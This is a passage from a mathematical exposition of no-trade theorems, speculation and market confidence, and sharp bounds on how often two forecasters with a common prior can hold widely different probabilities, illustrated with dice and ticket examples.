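Aumann's theorem still holds for Ann, because the overlap of her first two information sets, {3, 4}, is itself one of her information sets, and subtracting it corrects the double counting. The subtraction breaks the argument for a bet, because a large expected gain at 3 or 4 then reduces the total. Geanakoplos (1989) identified the exact conditions on such errors under which people cannot agree to disagree, under which it cannot be common knowledge that they are speculating, and under which they cannot speculate in equilibrium. Each condition is strictly stronger than the one before, and even the last is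 weaker than having a partition.

Two people can both expect to gain from a small bet even when their opinions are nearly common knowledge. In the example of the eleven tickets, Ann knew that the ticket was not 11 and so was certain of "ten or less", Ben gave it probability 9/10, and these opinions were common 0.9-belief. If Ann pays Ben 95 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the ticket is ten or less, each expects to gain 5 cents. Opinions that are common p-belief can differ by at most 1 − p, so the two people's expected gains from a one-dollar bet add up to at most 1 − p. But if Ben conditions on Ann's acceptance, he can rule out 11, and he will no longer sell at 95 cents.

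### Trade to share risk or meet a need

The theorem applies only if the traders had nothing to gain from trading before their private information arrived. A farmer who sells next year's wheat to avoid the risk of a low price, or a family that sells shares to pay for a roof, can gain from trading even without private information. Private information can prevent these trades, but it doesn't always.

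Morris considers a sale in which the buyer values an object at c more than a common value and the seller values it at c less, so both gain c if they trade at the common value. There is a small probability that the object is worth M less and only the seller knows it, and an equal probability that it is worth M more and only the buyer knows it. Let δ be the probability, for a buyer without special knowledge, that the seller knows the object is worth less. This buyer gains c with probability 1 − δ and loses M − c with probability δ, so she should buy only if δ(M − c) is at most (1 − δ)c.

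With c = $1 and M = $21, she expects to gain 16 cents from the sale if δ, the chance of facing someone better informed, is 4 per cent. If δ is 5 per cent, she expects to lose 5 cents and should refuse, even though the sale would usually benefit both sides.

Trade may fail even below that risk, because the buyer must weigh the possible loss against gains she makes only if ordinary sellers are still willing to sell. She should go ahead only if her probability that an ordinary seller will trade is at least the loss ratio, δ(M − c) / [(1 − δ)c]. At δ = 4 per cent, this is about 83 per cent. The seller needs the same confidence in her, and each must expect the other to have it. Morris calls this *market confidence*, and suggests that its loss helps explain why markets for asset-backed securities shut down in 2008, including those for assets that had suffered no obvious losses.

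### Traders who do not respond to information

Many models of financial markets restore trade by adding *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to information. According to Dow and Gorton, economists first introduced them as a way around the no-trade results. In the best-known model of this kind, from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), an insider profits because noise trading disguises the insider's orders.

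The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* describe the version with one auction. The insider knows the true value v of a share, which is normally distributed around a publicly known price with standard deviation s. Noise traders submit a net order with mean zero and standard deviation n. A market maker sees only the total order and sets the price.

We can solve the model in three steps:

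1. Suppose the price rises by k dollars for each share in the total order. An insider who buys x shares of a stock worth g dollars more than its public price expects to earn (g − kx)x. This is largest when x = g/(2k).
2. Competition forces the market maker to set the price equal to the expected value given the total order. This requires k = s/(2n).
3. The insider's average profit is then s²/(4k), which equals ns/2.

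If the value is typically $10 away from the public price, and noise orders typically amount to 1,000 shares, each extra share in the order raises the price by half a cent. When the share is worth $10 more than the public price, the insider buys 1,000. Their order raises the price by $5, which leaves an expected profit of $5 a share, or $5,000. The market maker breaks even on average, so the insider's profit comes from the noise traders. As the typical noise order shrinks towards zero, so does the profit, and we are back at the no-trade result.

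### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Milgrom and Stokey ended their paper with an awkward consequence of the second theorem about prices. If prices reveal everything, traders cannot profit from gathering information, so why would they gather it? And if informed traders do not trade, how does their information get into the price?

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to gather. If they did, traders who paid for research would earn no more than those who only looked at the price, so they would stop paying for it. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect none of it, and someone who did a little could profit. Grossman and Stiglitz proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, leaving enough profit to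 pay for their research.

The paradox is consistent with the no-trade theorem, which takes people's information as given and does not cover how they got it. It gives someone deciding whether to trade a reason to expect that some people with costly information make money. Others must then lose money, and a trader who cannot identify them may be one of them.

### Speculation and bubbles

Tirole defined a *purely speculative* market as one in which the traders' gains sum to zero and nobody's existing position is correlated with the return on the asset, so nobody can use the market as insurance. Suppose traders share a prior and all learn what they can from the price. Given their own signal and the price, each must expect a gain of at least zero, or they would stay out. Averaging over their signals, each still expects at least zero given the price alone. Since the gains sum to zero, everyone's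 expected gain is exactly zero. Risk-averse people therefore do not trade, and risk-neutral people may trade but expect no gain.

Speculation of this kind is therefore possible only if some traders love risk, have different priors, ignore the price or want to hedge. Ignoring the price need not be foolish. Suppose some holders must sell 100 units at whatever price they can get, and risk-averse buyers will take 50 units for every dollar the price falls below the expected value. The price settles $2 below that value, and the buyers together expect to gain $200 at the sellers' expense.

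Tirole's version requires an equilibrium, in which traders correctly understand how prices relate to information, while Milgrom and Stokey assume common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* points out that either assumption, combined with a common prior and risk aversion, is enough for the no-trade result. Tirole's version is easier to apply in an anonymous market, where traders seldom know who is on the other side.

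People may also buy a share because they hope to resell it at a higher price. If traders look only one period ahead, this hope can push the share's price above the value of its expected dividends. Tirole proved that such bubbles disappear when a finite number of traders with a common prior plan over the whole future. To profit from the bubble, each trader must eventually sell and leave the market, but they cannot all do so because someone has to hold the shares.

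### Traders with different priors

If two people have different priors, they can bet on what a signal means. In an example from Morris, Ann alone sees a signal that points to one of two equally likely outcomes. She thinks the signal is right with probability 3/4, and Ben thinks the probability is 2/3. Ann will name an outcome, and Ben will pay her $24 if it is correct, but she will pay him $60 if it is not. Ann expects to gain (3/4) × 24 − (1/4) × 60 = $3, and Ben expects to gain (1/3) × 60 − (2/3) × 24 = $4. She has no reason to lie, since naming the other outcome would lose her $39 on average. She accepts the bet whatever she sees, so Ben learns nothing from her acceptance, and the procedure strikes out no cells.

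Their beliefs are not concordant, because they disagree about how reliable the signal is. The farmer and the miller disagreed only about the harvest, so they traded before the report but not after it.

Some differences in priors lead to no bets once people have their private information. Suppose Ann believes the die is loaded, with probability 1/2 for a 6 and 1/10 for each other number. When the helper says "not 6", she gives each remaining number 1/5, as she would for a fair die. She then bets like someone with Ben's prior, so there is no bet that both would accept, although they could have bet on the 6 before the helper spoke. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, use a similar example with five states to argue that only the posteriors matter for behaviour.

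*Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) examines which differences in priors lead to trade. The answer depends partly on whether signals ever become public. If Ann and Ben disagree about how often her signal will be favourable, they can bet on it only if he will eventually see it too, because otherwise she would report whichever signal paid her more. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) explains that requirements like this shrink the set of differences in priors that can lead to trade. Morris's work also contains a converse of the no-trade theorem, which makes the absence of acceptable bets a test for a common prior.

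People who trade may have different priors as well as private information. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* shows that the direction of trade then follows the disagreement in priors, not the private information, if gains and losses cancel out and people can write detailed enough contracts.

### When someone can check the value

Information can also prevent trade when priors differ. Suppose a security pays as many dollars as the die shows, and Ann always learns the number. Ben should not trade with her, whatever his prior, because she will sell only for more than the security is worth and buy only for less. *On the impossibility of insider trade in rational expectations equilibria* (2013) proves this for markets in which an insider knows the asset's true value.

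Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, asked how much less than this the insider can know. He calls a security *threshold verifiable* if its value is the same throughout C, or if some person has two cells within C such that every value the security could take in one is below every value it could take in the other. The security meets this condition if Ann hears only whether the number is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Her expected value is at most 3 in one case and at least 4 in the other, whatever her prior, so her expected value cannot be common knowledge.

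Galanis proved that threshold verifiability rules out trade for every set of priors. For securities that pay a different amount in each state, he also proved that if this condition fails, people trade under some priors. For example, suppose Ann hears whether the number is in {1, 6}, {2, 5} or {3, 4}, and Ben hears nothing. Ann can have a prior that makes her expected value $3.20 whichever set she hears, and Ben can have one that makes his $3.80. These expected values can be common knowledge, and Ben can buy from her at $3.50.

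People may trade a security even when they could work out its value by pooling what they know. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben each see one of two coins, so together they know whether the coins match. A security pays its holder a dollar if the coins match and costs the holder a dollar if they don't. If Ann gives a match probability 1/3 and Ben gives it 2/3, whichever side each sees, she expects to lose 33 cents by holding the security and he expects to gain 33 cents, so he buys it from her.

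The theorem is narrower than it looks, because Galanis counts a trade only if the traders' expected values are themselves common knowledge. Suppose Ann hears whether the number is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6} and, given her prior, values the security at $1.50 or $4.50. Ben hears nothing and is so confident of a 6 that he values it at $5.50. At a price of $5, she wants to sell and he wants to buy, whatever the number is, and this is common knowledge. The security is threshold verifiable, and they can trade it anyway. Before relying on verifiability for protection, it is therefore safer to look for someone who knows the value itself. (Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, stretch the word further, applying "trade" to computationally limited players who fail to settle into an equilibrium, with no private information involved.)

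Verifiability can also disappear as people talk. If Ann would recognise only the highest possible value, and she announces that she has not seen it, everyone can rule that value out. She may then have no decisive information about the remaining values, and people with different priors can start trading. Galanis therefore requires verifiability to hold after everyone has stopped learning from the conversation. Catastrophe bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their principal if a particular disaster happens. Sellers of these bonds rely on a lack of verifiability from the start, since investors buy them only because they believe that nobody in the market can know whether the disaster will happen.

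## Bounding how often two opinions can be far apart

If Ann and Ben know nothing about each other's probabilities, the bounds for opinions that are nearly common knowledge allow almost any gap between them in a particular case. But a common prior still limits how often a large gap can arise, whatever information the two receive. For example, their probabilities can be 99 percentage points apart in at most about 2 per cent of cases.

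The 2 per cent is a probability under the prior, before anyone has learned anything. Afterwards a large gap may be likely or even certain, as it is for Ann once she hears that the die shows 6.

### Pitman's bound

Krzysztof Burdzy proved in a 2009 book that the probability of a gap of d or more is at most 5(1 − d) when d is at least 0.9. Jim Pitman improved this to 2(1 − d) for every d above 1/2. His short proof appears in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019). We can restate the proof by calling a person *badly wrong* if they give A a probability of at most 1 − d and A happens, or a probability of at least d and A does not happen.

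1. If the gap is at least d, one person's probability is at most 1 − d and the other's is at least d.
2. If A happens, the person with the low probability is badly wrong. If it does not, the person with the high one is. So a gap of d or more always leaves someone badly wrong.
3. In each cell where Ann's probability is at most 1 − d, A takes up at most a share 1 − d of the cell. So the probability that she is in such a cell and A happens is at most (1 − d) × P(X ≤ 1 − d). In the same way, the probability that she gives A at least d and it does not happen is at most (1 − d) × P(X ≥ d).
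4. Since d is above 1/2, X cannot be both at most 1 − d and at least d, so P(X ≤ 1 − d) and P(X ≥ d) add up to at most 1. Ann is therefore badly wrong with probability at most 1 − d.
5. The same is true of Ben, so the probability that either of them is badly wrong is at most 2(1 − d).

With d = 0.8, Ann is badly wrong when the die shows 5, and Ben is badly wrong when it shows 6. Each event has probability 1/6, which is below the bound of 1/5 from step 4.

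No two people can reach 2(1 − d) unless d is 1. For Ann to be badly wrong with probability exactly 1 − d, her probability would always have to be either d or 1 − d, and the same goes for Ben. But then they could never be more than 2d − 1 apart, which is less than d.

### The sharp bound

Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, found the largest possible probability of a gap of d or more. For d above 1/2, it is

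2(1 − d) / (2 − d).

With d = 0.8 the bound is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3, which the die example attains. So no set of private messages can put two people with a common prior 80 points apart more often than Ann and Ben are.

The die example is a case of a construction that Lester Dubins and Pitman published in 1980. Burdzy and Pitman describe it as a daisy. The centre contains the states where A is true, and equal petals around it contain the states where A is false. With two people there are two petals, and each person learns only whether the state lies in the other's petal. For the die, the centre is {1, 2, 3, 4}, Ann's petal is {5} and Ben's is {6}. To attain the bound for a given d, the centre must have probability d/(2 − d). For each of four values of d, the table gives a box of tickets that attains the bound. The event is that the ticket wins, and the helper tells Ann whether the ticket is red and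 Ben whether it is blue.

| Gap d | Pitman's bound | Sharp bound | Winning tickets | Red losing tickets | Blue losing tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.571 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0200 | 0.0198 | 99 | 1 | 1 |

The two bounds differ by a factor of 2 − d, so for extreme gaps the simple one loses almost nothing.

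The prior probability of A need not be 2/3 for a gap of 0.8 to have probability 1/3. Suppose Ann and Ben both see a fair coin tossed. If it lands heads, A is "four or less", and if it lands tails, A is "five or six". With tails, each probability x becomes 1 − x, so the gaps stay the same, but the prior probability of A is now 1/2. By changing the coin's bias, we can attain the bound for any prior between 1/3 and 2/3. Burdzy and Pitman left the exact limit for other priors as an open problem.

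### How the proof works

The main step is a lemma about two overlapping events. Let G be one of Ann's cells and H one of Ben's, and suppose her probability in G is at least d higher than his in H. Then the probability of G ∩ H is at most 1 − d times the probability of G ∪ H.

To see why, let g be the probability of the part of G outside H, h the probability of the part of H outside G, and m the probability of the overlap. The difference is greatest when A fills all of the first part and none of the second. If A fills a share b of the overlap, the difference is then

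(g + bm)/(g + m) − bm/(m + h).

This is linear in b, so its maximum is at b = 0 or b = 1. At b = 0 it is 1 − m/(g + m), and at b = 1 it is 1 − m/(m + h). Both are at most 1 − m/(g + m + h), which is 1 minus the overlap's share of the union. So if the difference is at least d, the overlap's share of the union is at most 1 − d.

P(G) + P(H) counts the overlap twice, so the lemma can be rewritten as

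P(G and H) ≤ (1 − d)/(2 − d) × (P(G) + P(H)).

If each of Ann's cells is far from at most one of Ben's, and each of his from at most one of hers, we can add this up over the pairs of cells that are far apart. Ann's cells have total probability 1, and so do Ben's, so the sum is at most 2(1 − d)/(2 − d). The die example meets this condition, since Ann's {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is far only from Ben's {5}, and her {6} is far only from his {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}.

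The difficult case is a cell that is far from several others. Burdzy and Pal first round the opinions so that each person has finitely many cells. They then simplify the arrangement step by step until the lemma applies, lowering the probability of a large gap by at most an arbitrarily small amount. Burdzy and Pitman called this proof long and difficult and asked for a simpler one.

*Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) gives an independent proof that starts with the coin toss described above. After the toss, the opinions x and y occur together when A is true as often as 1 − x and 1 − y do when A is false. So the proof only needs to cover the states where A is true, which contain half of the large gaps.

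Among the cases where people give A a 20 per cent chance, A is false four times as often as it is true. Likewise, among the cases where they give it an 80 per cent chance, A is true four times as often as it is false. In general, among the cases where people give A a probability of at most 1 − d, A is false at least d/(1 − d) times as often as it is true.

Let L be the probability of a large gap while A is true. In each such gap, one person has a low opinion and the other has a high one. Suppose the person with the high opinion is always certain of A. Then the high opinions have a total probability of at least L/(1 − d), made up of L for the people in these gaps and at least L × d/(1 − d) to balance the low opinions. The two people's opinions in the states where A is true have a total probability of 1 (one half each), so L + L/(1 − d) is at most 1. This gives L ≤ (1 − d)/(2 − d), and doubling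 it to include the states where A is false gives the bound.

If a low opinion's partner is slightly less than certain, that partner can also help balance another low opinion. The first low opinion must then be lower still to keep the gap at d, so it needs more high opinions to balance it. Cichomski and Osękowski follow this chain of requirements with dynamic programming and show that the help given to the second low opinion never outweighs the extra high opinions needed for the first.

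### Checking a record of disagreements

Both bounds require only that each person is calibrated, so we can apply them to a list of real forecasts without knowing what information the forecasters had:

1. Fix a list of questions and a value of d above 1/2 before looking at the forecasts.
2. Find the share of questions on which the two forecasts differ by d or more.
3. Compare it with 2(1 − d)/(2 − d), allowing for chance.

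Suppose two analysts forecast 200 unrelated events and differ by 80 points or more on 90 of them. That is 45 per cent of the events, which is above the limit of 33 per cent. The standard error for 200 questions is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and at least one analyst must be miscalibrated. We can say this before any of the events is settled, though we cannot yet say which analyst it is. The cause may be different priors, poor updating, or a shared prior that is badly wrong about the world.

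The most common mistake is to choose questions because the analysts disagreed about them. If an editor commissions articles only from people with opposite views, their opinions will be far apart however well calibrated they are. It is also a mistake to rely on questions that depend on a common cause, such as 50 forecasts about one election, because they amount to only a few independent cases.

If two people's opinions are far apart less often than the limit allows, that does not show that they have a common prior. The limit is generous, since they would reach it only if someone arranged their information for that purpose.

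### Gaps of one half or less

When d is 1/2 or less, two people with a common prior can be at least d apart with probability 1. Suppose A is the event that a fair coin lands heads, and Ben sees the coin but Ann does not. Her probability for A stays at 1/2 and his becomes 0 or 1, so they are always 50 points apart. The sharp bound on this probability is close to 2/3 when d is just above 1/2, and it jumps to 1 at d = 1/2.

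In this extreme case, one person knows everything the other knows. For larger gaps, this produces fewer disagreements than separate pieces of information do. Burdzy and Pitman proved that if Ben knows everything Ann knows, their opinions differ by d or more with probability at most 1 − d. At d = 0.8, the limit is 1/5, compared with 1/3 when each can have separate information.

Let x be Ann's probability for A. We can assume that x is at most 1/2, since otherwise we can consider the opposite event. Within Ann's cell, Ben's probability averages x. It can differ from x by at least d only by rising to x + d or more, which is impossible unless x is at most 1 − d. Because Ben's probability is never negative and averages x, it reaches x + d with probability at most x/(x + d), which is at most 1 − d for every x up to 1 − d. This limit is attained if A has prior probability 1 − d, Ann learns nothing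 and Ben learns whether A is true.

### The average gap

Two people's opinions can differ by 1/2 every time, but the average gap is at most 2P(A)(1 − P(A)), which is never above 1/2. Dubins and Pitman proved in 1980 that the larger of the two opinions averages at most P(A)(2 − P(A)). The gap is twice the larger opinion minus the sum of both, and the sum averages 2P(A), so the average gap is at most 2P(A)(2 − P(A)) − 2P(A) = 2P(A)(1 − P(A)). The average gap equals this bound when one person knows whether A is true and the other knows nothing.

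In the die example the average gap is (1/3)(4/5) = 4/15, or about 0.27, well below the limit of 4/9. So the arrangement that makes an 80-point gap most frequent is far from maximizing the average gap. No single arrangement can attain the sharp bound for every d, because its average gap would then be about 0.69, which is above the limit.

The average squared gap is at most P(A)(1 − P(A)). Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues proved this with a geometric argument in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), and Stanisław Cichomski proved it independently in a master's thesis, *Maximal Spread of Coherent Distributions* (2020). The geometric argument treats random quantities as arrows from a common starting point, where an arrow's squared length is the average square of the quantity.

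1. Let the arrow a stand for the truth minus the prior. This quantity is 1 − P(A) if A happens and −P(A) if not, and its average square is P(A)(1 − P(A)).
2. Let the arrows x and y stand for X − P(A) and Y − P(A).
3. In each of Ann's cells, the truth minus X averages zero, while X − P(A) is constant. So the product of a − x and x averages zero, which for arrows means that they are at right angles. Ann's opinion is the *projection* of the truth onto what she can know.
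4. If the lines from a point to the two ends of a segment meet at a right angle, the point lies on the sphere that has the segment as its diameter. So the tip of x lies on the sphere whose diameter is a, and so does the tip of y.
5. Two points on a sphere are at most a diameter apart. The average of (X − Y)² is therefore at most the squared length of a, which is P(A)(1 − P(A)).

Two opinions are a full diameter apart if, for example, one person stays at the prior while the other knows the truth. The die example comes close in a different way, with an average squared gap of 16/75 (about 0.213) against a limit of 2/9 (about 0.222).

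The bound on the mean squared gap also usefully limits how often large gaps occur when A is unlikely. A gap of at least d has a square of at least d², so its probability is at most P(A)(1 − P(A))/d². If A has prior probability 5 per cent, a gap of 80 points or more has probability at most 0.0475/0.64, or about 7 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the sharp bound that does not depend on the prior.

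### The most polarising policy

Arieli and colleagues used these limits to study a sender who decides what two receivers will learn and wants their opinions to be as far apart as possible. The receivers share a prior and know the sender's policy. If A has prior probability 1/2, the sender maximises both the average gap and the average squared gap by telling one receiver everything and the other nothing.

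This changes if the sender maximises the average cubed gap, which gives large gaps more weight. Telling one receiver everything and the other nothing then gives (1/2)³ = 1/8. Suppose instead that the sender rolls a four-sided die, A is the event that it shows 1 or 2, and the sender tells Ann only whether it shows 4 and Ben only whether it shows 3. If the die shows 1 or 2, both give A probability 2/3. If it shows 3 or 4, which happens with probability 1/2, one of them gives A probability 0 and the other gives it 2/3. The average cubed gap is therefore (1/2)(2/3)³ = 4/27, about 0.148, which is more than 1/8.

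The six-sided die does better still if we add the coin that brings the prior to 1/2.

| Policy (prior 1/2) | Gap | How often | Average gap | Average square | Average cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One knows all, the other nothing | 1/2 | Always | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Four-sided die | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| Six-sided die and coin | 4/5 | 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.213 | 0.171 |

Kravchenko (2024), in *Coherent distributions*, found the best policy for every power of the gap when the prior is 1/2. Up to a power of about 2.2575, it is to tell one receiver everything. Beyond that, it is a daisy combined with its mirror image by a public coin toss, as in the last row of the table. Such a policy produces a gap of d with probability 2(1 − d)/(2 − d), so the sender only has to choose the d that maximises

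d^α × 2(1 − d)/(2 − d),

where α is the power. For the cube, the best d is about 0.785, which gives 0.1712, barely more than the six-sided die's 0.1707.

To prove that no policy does better, Kravchenko used linear programming, and his method can be read as a set of side bets. Someone who gives A probability x could agree to pay 1 − x times some stake if A happens and receive x times the stake if it does not. The expected gain is zero, so adding the results of such bets to the cubed gap leaves its average unchanged, whatever the receivers learn. Each person's stake may depend on their opinion. If we can choose the stakes so that the cubed gap plus the results of the bets never exceeds M, for any pair of opinions and either outcome, then the average cubed gap cannot exceed M. Kravchenko found stakes for which M equals the average that the best policy achieves.

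For a very high power α, the maximum is close to 2/(eα), where e is about 2.718. Cichomski and Osękowski (2024) proved this by a different method in *Coherent Distributions on the Square*. The gap that attains this maximum is close to 1 − 1/α and has probability close to 2/α.

### Opinions that move in opposite directions

Disagreement can also mean that one person's opinion tends to be above the prior when the other's is below it. The usual measure is the *covariance*, the average of (X − P(A))(Y − P(A)), which is negative when this happens. Arieli and colleagues proved that its lowest possible value at a prior of 1/2 is only −1/32.

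The arrows x, y and a give a short proof. The right angle between x and a − x means that x² and the product of a and x have the same average, and the same is true of y. So

average of 2xy = average of (x + y)² − average of a(x + y) = average of (x + y − a/2)² − (1/4) × average of a².

The first term on the right is never negative, and the average of a² is P(A)(1 − P(A)), so the covariance is at least −P(A)(1 − P(A))/8. This bound is −1/32 when P(A) is 1/2.

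An example with eight equally likely tickets attains this value. Tickets 1, 2, 3 and 8 win. The helper tells Ann whether the ticket's number is from 1 to 4 or from 5 to 8, so her probability of a win is 3/4 or 1/4. He tells Ben the number only if it is 4 or 8, so Ben's probability is 0 for ticket 4, 1 for ticket 8 and 1/2 otherwise. Ann's information usually points to the right outcome, and Ben learns only the exceptions, so whenever his probability moves away from the prior, it moves in the opposite direction from hers.

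Kravchenko showed that two people can attain the bound of −P(A)(1 − P(A))/8 if and only if the prior is between 1/3 and 2/3. For the six-sided die and "four or less", they attain it if the helper tells Ann only whether the number is 1 or 2 and tells Ben only whether it is 3 or 4. The covariance is then −1/36, compared with −4/225, or about −1/56, in the original die example. For a prior below 1/3, the lowest covariance is −[P(A)(1 − P(A))/(1 + P(A))]², and a daisy attains it. For a prior above 2/3, the lowest covariance is the same as for the opposite event, whose prior is below 1/3.

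Two people's opinions can still have a correlation as close to −1 as we like. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so a correlation near −1 means that the opinions reliably move in opposite directions, however small the movements are. Suppose a ticket is drawn from a box that holds one winning ticket, 99 red losing tickets and 99 blue losing tickets. The helper tells Ann whether the ticket is red and tells Ben whether it is blue. Ann's probability that the ticket wins is 0 if it is red and 1% otherwise, and Ben's is 0 if it is blue and 1% otherwise. In 198 cases out of 199, one of them gives a probability of 0 and the other gives 1%. The correlation is −0.99, though their opinions are never more than one percentage point apart.

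Two people can hold opposing opinions almost all the time only if those opinions are close together. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and each person's opinion is always either r or 1 − r, with r above 1/2. Arieli and colleagues showed that the two people must hold the same opinion with probability at least 2r − 1. They may therefore agree as little as 2 per cent of the time if their opinions are always 51 or 49 per cent, but must agree at least 80 per cent of the time if their opinions are always 90 or 10 per cent.

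The correlation cannot be exactly −1. If it were, Ann would be above the prior exactly when Ben was below it, and that event would be common knowledge whenever it happened. By the version of Aumann's theorem for ranges, their ranges would then have to overlap, which is impossible because Ann's would lie above the prior and Ben's below it. For example, if Ann's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Ben's cannot always be 1 minus hers.

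### Independent opinions

Two people's opinions about the same event can be *independent*, meaning that, under the prior, learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. Suppose a machine works only if both of its parts work, and each part works independently with probability 0.8. Ann tests one part and Ben tests the other. Ann assigns probability 0.8 to the machine working if her part works and 0 if it does not, and Ben does the same with his. Their opinions differ by 0.8 when exactly one part works, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

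Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that for d above 1/2, the probability that independent opinions are d or more apart is at most 2d(1 − d), a bound the machine attains. Cichomski and Petrov (2022) proved the conjecture in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture*. The limit is 0.48 at d = 0.6, 0.32 at 0.8 and 0.18 at 0.9, compared with 0.571, 0.333 and 0.182 without independence. Independence therefore makes little difference to how often large gaps can arise.

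The proof restates the question as one about filling squares in a grid, a picture Cichomski also uses in a talk. Someone picks a square at random, Ann learns its row and Ben learns its column, and A is the event that the square is filled. Ann's probability is the share of filled squares in her row, and Ben's is the share in his column. In a 10-by-10 grid, we get the machine by filling the block where the first 8 rows meet the first 8 columns. If a row and column together leave A uncertain, Cichomski and Petrov replace that square with many smaller ones and fill them at random in proportion to A's probability there.

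They then prove that in an n by n grid, when k is above n/2, at most 2k(n − k) pairs of a row and a column can differ by k or more filled squares. With n = 10 and k = 8, this is 32 pairs out of 100. To see why, sort the rows and the columns from fullest to emptiest, and compare row 1 with column 8, row 2 with column 9, and row 3 with column 10. If each row had at least 8 more filled squares than its column, the three rows would have at least 24 filled squares in the first 7 columns, which contain only 21 squares of those rows. So at least one comparison falls short of 8, and it still does if we replace the row with an emptier one or the column with a fuller one. Cichomski and Petrov apply the same reasoning with rows and columns exchanged, and count the remaining pairs.

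Arieli and colleagues proved that if everyone's opinions have the same distribution and can take more than one value, they cannot all be independent once the group is large enough. The sphere helps explain why. The arrows of independent opinions are at right angles to one another, and each is the projection of a onto its own direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up to at most the squared length of a, so the variances of the opinions add up to at most P(A)(1 − P(A)). If the prior is 1/2 and each person is equally likely to end up at 3/4 or 1/4, each variance is 1/16 and the limit is 1/4, so at most four people could hold such opinions independently.

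### Larger groups

Pitman's argument extends to n people. If two of them are d or more apart, someone is badly wrong, and each person is badly wrong with probability at most 1 − d. So the probability that the highest and lowest opinions differ by d or more is at most n(1 − d). Cichomski and Osękowski's proof gives the sharp bound, which is n(1 − d)/(2 − d), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

| People | Gap of 0.8 | Gap of 0.9 | Gap of 0.99 | Largest possible average gap between highest and lowest |
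|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.182 | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.030 | 0.586 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.059 | 0.800 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.900 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |

With six people, the common prior no longer limits how often two of them are 80 points apart. Cichomski and Osękowski's construction shows how this can happen every time. Suppose a box holds six winning and six losing tickets, with each set numbered from 1 to 6, and that the six people have the same numbers. The helper tells each person if the ticket has their own number and, if so, whether it wins. Otherwise he says "winner" or "loser", and everyone knows that he tells the truth unless the ticket has the next person's number, when he says the opposite. (Person 1 comes after person 6.)

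If person 2 hears "winner", the ticket is winner 1, 4, 5 or 6, or loser 3, so person 2 assigns probability 4/5 to a win. Likewise, if person 2 hears "loser", they assign probability 1/5 to a win. If the ticket is winner 3, person 3 is certain that it wins, while person 2 has heard "loser" and assigns probability 1/5 to a win, so their probabilities are 80 percentage points apart. Whatever the ticket, the person with its number knows whether it wins, and the person before them assigns probability 4/5 to a win if it loses and 1/5 if it wins.

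For n ≥ 5 people, the largest possible average gap between the highest and lowest opinions is (n − 2)/(n − 1). A ring of this kind reaches that maximum because the gap is the same whichever ticket is drawn.

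## Testing whether a set of opinions fits any common prior

The limits on large gaps use only part of what a record of forecasts contains. Suppose an observer has a table of how often each pair of opinions occurs, such as Ann at 80 per cent with Ben at 20. The observer does not know what Ann and Ben had learned, and none of the questions has been settled yet. The table is *feasible* if some information, given to two people with a common prior, would produce it. (Probabilists call such a table *coherent*.)

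With one forecaster, Ann, any list of opinions that averages to the prior is feasible. We can mark each case with an opinion x, let A be true in a share x of the cases marked x, and tell Ann only the mark, so that her opinion is x.

With two forecasters, each one's average probability for an event A must equal A's prior probability, but that is not enough for their opinions to fit a common prior. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)*, consider a table in which, half of the time, Ann is certain that A is true and Ben is certain that it is false, and the other half of the time the reverse holds. Each forecaster's probabilities average 1/2. But under a common prior, A must be true whenever someone gives it probability 1 and false whenever someone gives it probability 0, so these two opinions can never occur together.

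### Filling in the outcomes

If the observer also knew the outcomes, they could test each forecaster separately, because Morris showed that a table that includes the outcomes fits a common prior exactly when each forecaster is calibrated. Without the outcomes, the observer must check whether they can be filled in so that Ann and Ben are both calibrated.

Sometimes simple arithmetic settles it. An example from Cichomski and Osękowski, restated as 56 equally likely cases, has four pairs of opinions:

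| Ann's opinion | Ben's opinion | Cases | Cases where A must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/4 | 24 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 4 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 3/4 | 24 | 21 |

Ann gives A probability 1/8 only in the first row, so A is true in 3 of that row's 24 cases. Ben gives A probability 1/4 in 28 cases, so A must be true in 7 of them, which include all 4 cases in the second row. Since A is true in only 4 of the cases where Ann's probability is 1/2, it is false throughout the third row. A must then be true in 21 cases in the last row to match Ben's probability of 3/4, and the same number matches Ann's 7/8. The table is therefore feasible and can be filled in only one way.

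In the second row, A is certain even though neither person gives it more than an even chance. An observer can work this out from the table without knowing what either person has learned.

### The quantitative agreement theorem

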